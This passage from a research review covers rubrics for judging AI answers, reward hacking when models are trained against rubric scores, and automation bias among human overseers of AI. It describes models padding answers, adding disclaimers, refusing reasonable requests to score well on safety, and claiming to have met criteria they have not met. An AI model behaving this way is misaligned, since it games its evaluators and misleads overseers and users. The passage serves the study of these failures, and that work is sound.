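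AI models can write criteria quickly and cheaply, so they might fill the gaps that experts leave. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how good those criteria are. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, chosen to be difficult. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing either answer. AI judges then tried to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human one.

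| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

AI judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Asking for more AI-written rubrics didn't close the gap. Depending on the method, the AI rubrics included 26% to 54% of the criteria that people considered essential.

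The missing criteria were often ones a sensible person would take for granted. In one case, a user asked what 120,000 would come to after 30 years of saving, but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The AI rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

These results exaggerate the gap in ordinary use because the researchers selected pairs likely to mislead a judge. They also seem to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that AI-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics. But the AI in that experiment worked from a reference answer, which showed what a good answer should contain. The models in *RubricBench* had to work that out from the request.

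The human rubrics are also evidence against a strong version of criteria drift. People who hadn't seen the answers wrote criteria that led a judge to the preferred answer in up to 85% of difficult pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the judges misapplied the criteria. One judge marked an answer as lacking the complete code that the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its explanation. Zhang and colleagues also blame ambiguity in the preferences.

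A more ambitious approach is to write down how experts reason about a whole type of case. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this for AI answers about the news. Most of them work for Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they have a stake in the method. They interviewed senior experts about particular AI outputs, using techniques adapted from cognitive task analysis, and turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts applied the standards to new cases, and the team adjusted an AI judge until it matched those experts' labels.

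Even neutrality could be partly codified. The experts settled on a flowchart that starts with the type of request the user made. If the user asked for a one-sided argument, for example, writing one counts as neutral. Two experts applying the standards independently reached an alpha of 0.72 on whether answers were neutral, which is respectable for such a contested idea. They reached 0.65 on which way the biased answers leaned, just below the team's target of 0.67.

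To see what the experts had added, the team asked two AI coding agents to write their own rubrics for judging the sources an answer cites. The agents got a short description of the task and some examples, but none of the experts' labels.

| Agreement with the experts | Expert-guided judge | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
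| Sourcing of the whole answer (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model can't recover expert standards without guidance. Their comparison doesn't show that the interviews were responsible, because the expert-guided judge also had the experts' definition of a bad source and had been adjusted to match their labels, while the two agents had to guess what the experts would count as bad. A fairer test would compare the expert-guided judge with an agent given the same labels but not the standards, to show what the written reasoning adds.

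The last row of the table is more relevant to how much a rubric captures. The expert-guided judge classified individual sources well, but its scores for whole answers correlated only 0.37 with the experts'.

### Whether necessary conditions are enough

Lee and colleagues have a good reply to some of these criticisms, which is that a rubric doesn't have to capture the expert's whole verdict. Their rubric lists necessary conditions and leaves scientific merit to the scientists. If a condition really is necessary, a reviewer can reject any paper that fails it without asking an expert. This saves a lot of time when most of the work is bad. In their study, 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity checks, often because they reported work the agent had never done.

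The reply holds only if people use the rubric to reject work. GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers met about 84% of the criteria written for their particular projects, but none met all of them. A weighted sum can also give a high score to an answer that fails an essential criterion. Aich and colleagues propose calculating the highest score an answer can keep after failing one such criterion, which is 90% when there are ten equally weighted criteria.

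Experts can also be wrong about what is necessary. One draft rubric in *Into the Unknown* required a new method to draw on the literature of one narrow specialism, so it could have failed a good paper that took its main idea from physics. A scientist widened the requirement to include physics, chemistry and applied mathematics. Rubric writers can find such mistakes by looking for work that the expert accepts but the rubric rejects.

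A medical answer must be free of dangerous errors, but a rubric can state that requirement only in very general terms. So the most important requirements may be the ones that need an expert to check. A list of minimum requirements will also become less useful as AI improves. When nearly every paper fails, reviewers can reject most of them using the list alone, but once most papers pass, the remaining decisions are about merit.

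### How to measure what the rubric leaves out

None of these studies measured residual skill, the valid part of a reviewer's judgement that a rule leaves out. Lee and colleagues treated the scientists' criticisms as correct, and Goldfarb and colleagues did the same with the experts' consensus. Such a study can't show that a rubric is right when it disagrees with an expert. A direct test of residual skill needs a standard of correctness independent of both.

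Researchers could use planted errors to measure how much of a clinician's judgement a rubric misses. They could take pairs of medical answers that the rubric scored equally and that differ only in one sentence, where an error was planted, and ask clinicians whether they would approve them. Each clinician should see only one answer from a pair, since comparing the two would reveal the error. If clinicians rejected 50% of the altered answers and 20% of the originals, the 30-point difference would reflect skill that the rubric's scores had missed. With 380 pairs, the margin of error would be about six points. Farrow and colleagues had clinicians assess how much the planted errors mattered, which doesn't show whether the clinicians would have caught the errors while reviewing.

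For ordinary work, the standard could be a later outcome, such as whether a program failed in use. An expert would give an overall verdict before seeing the rubric, and other people would score the same work against it. The lens model's measure of residual skill, C, then comes from three correlations:

C = (*r*<sub>EO</sub> − *r*<sub>ER</sub> × *r*<sub>RO</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>ER</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>RO</sub>²))

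Suppose an expert's verdict correlates 0.55 with the outcome and 0.70 with the rubric score, and the rubric score correlates 0.60 with the outcome. The correlation between verdict and outcome, after controlling for the rubric score, is then (0.55 − 0.70 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.60²)), or about 0.23. The rubric predicts the outcome better than the expert does, but the expert still knows something that the rubric leaves out. Combining the two optimally would raise the correlation with the outcome from 0.60 to about 0.63, which may not be worth an expert's fee on every case.

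The project could then ask the expert to explain the cases where the rubric was wrong and the expert was right, turn the explanations into new criteria, and repeat the test on fresh work. If C fell close to zero, the missing judgement could be written down, but nobody had done it yet. If C stayed at 0.23 after several rounds of careful revision, that would be good evidence that part of the expert's skill can't be put into a rubric.

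## What happens to a rubric when an AI is trained against it

A rubric that leaves out part of an expert's judgement can still rank ordinary answers fairly well, because good answers tend to be good in several ways. Someone who recommends the right tests usually gets the dose right too, so a score based only on the tests is still some evidence about the dose. Training a model on rubric scores, as Gunjal and colleagues did, can break this correlation, because whatever raises the score becomes more common, even if it makes the answers worse.

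Suppose adding a sentence to a medical answer has a 30% chance of meeting another rubric criterion, worth 5 points, and a 10% chance of introducing a false claim. The physician who wrote the rubric may have left out a penalty for false claims because it seemed obvious that they are bad. Without a penalty, each extra sentence gains 1.5 points on average, so training makes the answers longer. A penalty of 20 points per false claim would turn that gain into an average loss of half a point.

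Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises without the improvement its developers wanted. Shan and Shao describe several forms of this with rubrics. A model may pad its answers to look complete, refuse reasonable requests to score well on safety, or simply announce that it has met a requirement. They also report that developers increasingly use rubric-like criteria to train production models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4.

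### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that training against a rubric can go wrong. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may reward the wrong things even when the judge applies it correctly.

They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of AI-generated rubrics. In each subject, one run used a weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but played no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with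 the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the model's answers to 300 test questions in each subject. They identified the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by each criterion's importance, that all three panel judges reject. This is a cautious measure, because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel judge accepts it.

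| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the weak judge's medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved. Larger models trained with the weak judge showed a similar rise in undeserved credit. On HealthBench, which the researchers hadn't used in training, scores with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. Scores with the strong judge reached 31.6%.

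A developer might not have spotted this problem by testing the judges on ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical experts' pass-or-fail labels on answers from older models. On a 100-point measure that counts passes and fails equally, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, about the same as the panel members. The two judges were only about four points apart, but training a model against them produced very different results.

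The study collected 53,447 undeserved credits, and an AI model sorted them into three kinds. The examples below are invented to fit the study's definitions.

| How the judge goes wrong | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three symptoms, and the answer lists two |
| It treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the patient should stop taking a drug, and the answer only says to stop |
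| It accepts a related point as the required one | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a specific change in the blood during pregnancy, and the answer says that pregnancy affects the blood |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost identical. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

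The second problem remained even with strong checking. The panel compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge, on 500 questions. When the panel judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

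| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the likely cause is that most criteria reward an answer for mentioning something. They had an AI model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which went from 25.6% to 60.4%. The answers nearly tripled in length and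 contained more false claims.

This imbalance is hard to fix because no list covers every way an answer might mislead, as Farrow and colleagues found with their planted errors. Training makes the problem worse because it can make an unlisted error common.

The judges without rubrics still had written instructions, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that rubrics miss something only holistic judgement can catch. The judges had to rate the five specific qualities in the table before giving an overall score, and pay special attention to false claims. The standard that the rubrics missed was therefore partly in writing already, in a few lines that would suit almost any medical question. Applying it still takes a judge who knows medicine, as with the general criterion in the vitamin D example. The judges also had to mark down padding, which probably helped the shorter answers.

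*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether adding a general standard to the training rubric would help, using a criterion about whether an answer was appropriate. After ordinary rubric training, the model's coverage score from a strict AI judge rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, but its score on physicians' criteria fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. With the extra criterion, the score on physicians' criteria was still only 34.2%. A developer relying on a more lenient judge, from the same family as the training judge, would have underestimated the damage, because that judge's scores on the physicians' criteria fell only from 78.0% to 69.8%.

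Rubrics with more penalties may hold up better. HealthBench's physicians put 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench questions, the trained model won when judged with the rubric but lost when judged without it on 33% of the questions where both methods produced a winner. The figure was 70% with the RubricHub rubrics. But the model hadn't been trained against HealthBench's criteria, so this doesn't show how well they would hold up in training.

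The study also has only one training run for each combination of judge and subject. The changes happened together, but the study doesn't prove that the mix of criteria caused them. Most importantly, the final arbiters were a panel of AI models, which the researchers had compared with human experts on individual criteria but not on which of two whole answers was better.

### Whether AI judges respond to the criteria

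A rubric can guide training only if the judge's verdicts depend on its criteria. To test this, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two AI models. They had another model rewrite one criterion for each to require the opposite, and checked the rewrites by hand. A judge that followed the criteria should have changed its verdict, but the AI judge they tested did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of the other's.

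This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The judge was a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in most of the cases where the verdict stayed the same, it marked both the original criterion and the reversed one "not met", which can be correct. If one criterion requires an answer to recommend aspirin and the reversed one requires it to advise against aspirin, an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both.

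A second experiment avoids this problem. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge two answers, one written to meet it and one written to violate it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It got both wrong in 17.8%, passing the bad answer and failing the good one.

Newer judges have a similar weakness. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. One answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gave it credit for meeting that requirement.

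To test how often graders give credit for a criterion that an answer doesn't meet, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. These mistakes affect training because training compares answers to the same question. If one answer asks for the patient's location and another doesn't, but both get credit, the criterion doesn't teach the model to ask.

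### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy is to keep changing which criteria count. In the main experiments of *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step and scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion gets no credit when that criterion is removed, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well.

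Some criteria in their data encourage stock phrases. A rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and two medical names for the condition, each used at least twice.

The training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to questions from other tests. These are its scores for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters:

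| | Medicine, all criteria | Medicine, half dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score during training | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. In science, the score began to fall near step 200 in both cases, and fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The advantage lasted when the researchers trained for longer, so dropout did more than delay the same collapse by a few hundred steps. But a developer could have got most of the benefit without dropout by stopping at the peak.

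Finding that peak normally takes a strong judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need one. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it was to produce the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

Dropping similar criteria together works better than dropping them separately. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. If they are dropped as a group, it disappears half the time. Grouping raised the strong judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But none of these methods can add a criterion that the rubric's author never wrote, so they only limit the harm from an incomplete rubric.

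### Revising criteria during training

Fan and Yoon instead revised the rubric as the model improved. An AI model proposed clearer wording, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A change took effect only if it improved agreement with a reference panel on other answers and kept the original meaning. The method also gave more weight to groups of criteria that the model being trained often failed. The judge had to check separately whether each answer contained the required content and whether the answer could support it.

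A model with 4 billion parameters had an accuracy of 8.8% on the hardest HealthBench questions before training, 10.6% after training against a fixed rubric and 13.0% with the full method. By the end, the method had revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria.

The final rubric worked poorly for training a fresh model, which suggests that the revisions hadn't captured the missing judgement. A model trained on the final rubric alone reached only 9.0%, recovering 5% of the full method's gain. On a test about dental X-rays, it recovered 20.7%. Fan and Yoon suggest that the rubric helped because it changed in step with the model's errors. Each setting was run only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the final rubric clearly lacked most of what made the method work.

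The method adds some judgement that the original rubric lacked. It limits the reward when claims anywhere in the answer lack support, and lowers it for padding or irrelevance. But this judgement comes from an AI judge's view of the whole answer, not from the revised criteria, which could only clarify requirements that were already there.

### Repairing rubrics before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the gaps in advance. One AI model writes an answer that earns full marks but contains a serious fault, and a second model confirms the fault. A third revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. The process runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the rubric was revised.

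Across nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures. The rubrics barely grew, so most of the gain came from better criteria. When the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing a faulty answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%. Similarly, He, Zhou and colleagues found that human experts improved their codebook most by deciding particular cases.

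Of the three remedies, this comes closest to supplying missing judgement, because it can add a requirement that nobody had written. But it can only cover faults that one AI model thinks of and another recognises, and no doctor or other expert confirmed them. The evidence that it reduces reward hacking is also indirect. The models trained on repaired rubrics kept their lead after adjustments for length and style, which suggests that the lead didn't come from padding.

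Rubric authors who know what the evidence supports can close more of the gap by specifying what an answer should avoid. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses tasks that no honest answer can fully complete, each with a statement of what the evidence allows an answer to claim. On 45 cases chosen to be difficult, misleading answers beat AI-written rubrics at least 36% of the time but never beat rubrics that followed this statement. The exact rates are uncertain, since changing only how the researchers verified the results moved one model's figure from 33% to 76%.

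*ClinAlign* (2026) found that models learned more from AI-drafted rubrics after physicians corrected them. Rubrics generated from a set of extracted health principles did about as well on the same 7,034 questions, so at least some of what the physicians contributed seems to carry over to new rubrics.

### The human comparison that is still missing

Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) reports stable training from fixed rubrics combined with questions that have checkable answers. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred a model trained in simulated consultations to its starting version in 87.6% of 97 cases. The trained model also scored better on automatically graded rubrics. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians also made a blind comparison between a rubric-trained model and its starting version.

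Nobody has reported such a comparison for the training runs where AI judges with and without a rubric reached opposite verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues relied on AI judges, as did the tests of the three remedies. Doctors could read the original and trained models' answers to the same questions, in random order and without a rubric, and choose the one they would rather a patient received. With 300 questions, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

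If the doctors preferred the original model about as often as the AI judges did, the rubrics would have left out something that matters to experts. If the doctors preferred the trained model, the instructions about padding and false claims may have misled the AI judges. The doctors should also explain their choices, because the remedy depends on their reasons. A developer can discourage padding with a simple length penalty, but needs a judge with enough medical knowledge to recognise false claims.

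## Whether trained reviewers catch an AI's mistakes

Doctors who know enough medicine to recognise a false claim may still accept one from an AI. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite grounds for doubting it. It is a particular problem for overseers, who have to notice when a finished, usually plausible output is wrong. Studies of frame-of-reference training mostly measured how close trainees' scores came to a target, which is a different skill from noticing errors.

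### Trained physicians with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions alongside the usual medical sources. Half the physicians received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers against a rubric without knowing which version each participant had received.

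The physicians given faulty suggestions scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians given faulty suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, they got about 62% of those right, so many of them resisted the bad advice or never read it. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

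This trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The result shows that 20 hours of AI training didn't prevent the harm, but not whether the training reduced it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or they might have lost 30.

It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap is hard to interpret as a measure of automation bias. A physician who spotted an error and rejected the suggestion still had to find the diagnosis alone, while the control group had a sound answer to read. Some of the gap may therefore come from the help the control group received.

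### What experience adds

Experience gives some idea of how much skill can protect a reviewer against an AI's mistakes, though it is not the same as training. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

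| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost the same, so a hospital that tested its reviewers only on those cases would conclude that novices were as good as experts. The experts did better only when the suggestions were wrong, and in those cases the experts were still wrong more than half the time.

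The figures probably exaggerate what happens in a clinic. The AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. But other studies also find that expertise partly protects people from being misled. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged tutoring decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, experienced tutors also gave the wrong answer on 66% of questions, compared with 75.5% for lay people. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, found a much larger benefit from more advanced radiology training. Its odds ratio of 0.09 would mean that this training cut the odds of being misled by about nine-tenths, but the study included only 20 residents.

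Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. A course on the weaknesses of language models may therefore address only part of the problem, because people find it hard to reject confident advice from anyone.

Doctors' skills may also fade when they rely on AI. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4% in the colonoscopies they still performed without AI. The patients or the season may have differed, so this evidence is preliminary. Even so, a project that hires experts to oversee an AI should probably keep giving them some cases to judge without it.

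### Errors that reviewers don't notice

An error can get past a reviewer who never notices it, who notices something odd but doesn't follow up, or who has no practical way to check. These failures need different remedies, and a low detection rate alone doesn't show which one occurred.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested people checking an AI grader, a task close to the work many AI projects need. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The instructions warned that the assistant could be wrong and told participants to "verify, don't copy", but didn't mention the planted errors.

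Participants disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, the largest possible on this scale. They were somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise than undeserved criticism.

Even a 10% false-alarm rate is a problem when errors are rare. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 1,000 scores badly wrong. Reviewers with these rates would challenge 22 of the 50 wrong scores and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so fewer than one in five challenges would be justified. Whoever handles the challenges might soon start to dismiss them.

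Reviewers can miss errors even when they aren't deferring to a machine. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 people without training in face comparison whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Most of the pairs were false matches, pictures of two different people whom a commercial face-recognition system would have mistaken for one. The reviewers didn't know what the system had decided. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches that would occur only at looser security settings. They accepted 21% of those that would occur even at much stricter settings, which are the pairs where the two strangers look most alike.

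The stricter setting is still safer overall. In a million comparisons between different people, a system set to a false-match rate of one in 1,000 would wrongly match about 1,000 pairs, and with these miss rates the reviewer would miss roughly 85 of them. At one in 100,000, the system would wrongly match about 10 pairs and the reviewer would miss about two. But the reviewer contributes much less at the stricter setting, catching about eight errors instead of about 900. The reviewers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, so at a strict enough setting their own mistakes could outnumber the ones they prevent.

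If language models also improve by eliminating the obvious mistakes first, their overseers will face fewer errors, but those errors will be harder to spot. A detection rate measured on an old model could then be too high for its successor. Edakoth and colleagues also found that false matches from some systems were nearly twice as hard to spot as those from others of similar accuracy, so a buyer who plans to rely on human review should test how well people can spot each system's mistakes.

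Training and rubrics can help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes if someone knows what the errors look like, but they are unlikely to help with kinds of error that nobody has anticipated. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier research in which inexperienced reviewers became more accurate after being told to look at particular facial features, an instruction much like a rubric.

Missing information is especially hard to notice. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The AI had left these images unmarked, so the readers had no wrong claim to check. A reviewer faces the same problem when a medical answer omits a drug interaction.

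### Cues about which answers to doubt

If reviewers can't check everything equally carefully, software could point them to the answers most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the 2025 trial, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with suggestions from a newer version of ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the suggestions for three. One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The ratings were averages from three AI models made by different developers.

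The group with the cue scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and possibly differently trained physicians, since the DecenTrialz listing required at least ten hours of training for entry. The result therefore doesn't show that the cue recovers half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial. This trial also had no untrained group, but it does show that trained physicians still had room to improve and that a tool could help them.

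The planted errors may have made the cue look more effective than it would be in practice. ChatGPT hadn't made these mistakes itself, so there was no particular reason to expect other AI models to share them. When a model makes a mistake on its own, models trained on similar data may make it too, as happened when three families of model all got the same spreadsheet task wrong. The light would then be green, and a physician who had learned to trust it might check less carefully than one with no light. A fair test would use errors that ChatGPT made on its own, and report results separately for those the other models missed.

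Another approach is to prompt people to think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on people checking AI-written plans and drafts, some with inserted errors. Those who had to consider the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, while those who got "what if" questions missed the most. The difference was fairly small, but it suggests that prompts need to direct reviewers to something that might be wrong as well as slow them down.

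### Doubts that reviewers don't pursue

Some reviewers notice a problem and carry on. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an AI agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent records its steps, with screenshots, so that users can check its work.

In the first study, users asked an AI agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of those users noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this defeated the point, but then added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

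More training in spotting errors wouldn't have helped that participant, who had already spotted one. A decision rule might have helped, such as one requiring users to reject any price that the agent estimated or took from an unofficial site. That rule would be easy to write because the warning sign is specific. Vaguer doubts are harder to turn into rules, but a project can still give reviewers the authority to stop a task and ensure they don't lose pay for doing so.

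When the AI's score was a planted error, participants in *EduPanel* rarely moved their own scores towards it (about 11 of 312 ratings). They changed their scores at similar rates whether the AI's score was a planted error (21%) or about right (17%), but that doesn't necessarily mean they had the problem described above. They had already scored the videos without seeing the AI's scores, so when they disagreed with a planted error, the right response was usually to leave their own score alone.

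If the AI's score had stood unless somebody objected, more than half of the planted errors would have gone through. This supports having reviewers commit to a verdict before they see the AI's. But that costs as much as doing the whole job by hand, and many companies want oversight to avoid that expense.

### Too little time or knowledge to check

Some reviewers lacked the knowledge to catch an error, however conscientious they were. One of the videos in *EduPanel* placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI grader flagged the mistake. General training in scepticism wouldn't teach reviewers when DNA replicates, but a reference answer would give them that fact, and a reviewer who knows biology would already have it.

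Lack of time can limit reviewers just as much. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most of them started marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had made them fall back into old habits from grading exams.

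The blind scores in *EduPanel* suggest that re-marking was a sensible way to catch errors, but it didn't fit into 20 minutes. On reflection, the participants preferred to concentrate on answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and borderline cases where a mistake could make a student fail. But they had to guess where the AI was weak because nobody had given them its error rates. An overseer could also mark a random sample blind. If the AI gets 5% of a large batch wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The overseer would learn whether the system needs attention, but most of the individual mistakes would remain.

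In a default judgment, a judge rules for the party that sued because the other side never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that court attorneys in Los Angeles average about four minutes per case to check over a dozen legal requirements. Research assistants who applied the same requirements from written guidelines took 14.1 minutes. In a sample of 92 debt-collection requests, six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, and the court had granted all six.

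The researchers built an AI assistant that recommends a verdict on each requirement and quotes the supporting passages from the case file so that the reviewer can check them. They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, gave them all a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, and let half of them use the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They gained most when they had to search many pages for a date, an amount or an address. When the claimant had asked for more money than the original complaint allowed, students rejected the request in 17 of 18 reviews with the assistant and 11 of 18 without it. Students with the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation where unaided students would have been right, but they caught most of its mistakes.

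Because both groups had the training and the checklist, the difference between them measures the value of the assistant. Even the students without it rejected 8 of 11 cases with the most serious defects, while the court had rejected none of the six such cases in its sample. Some combination of training, a checklist and more time probably explains this, but the study can't separate their effects.

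On most requirements, students with the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, and these differences could be due to chance. The assistant clearly helped the students, but there is weaker evidence that the students improved on the assistant.

### Why some tools make errors harder to see

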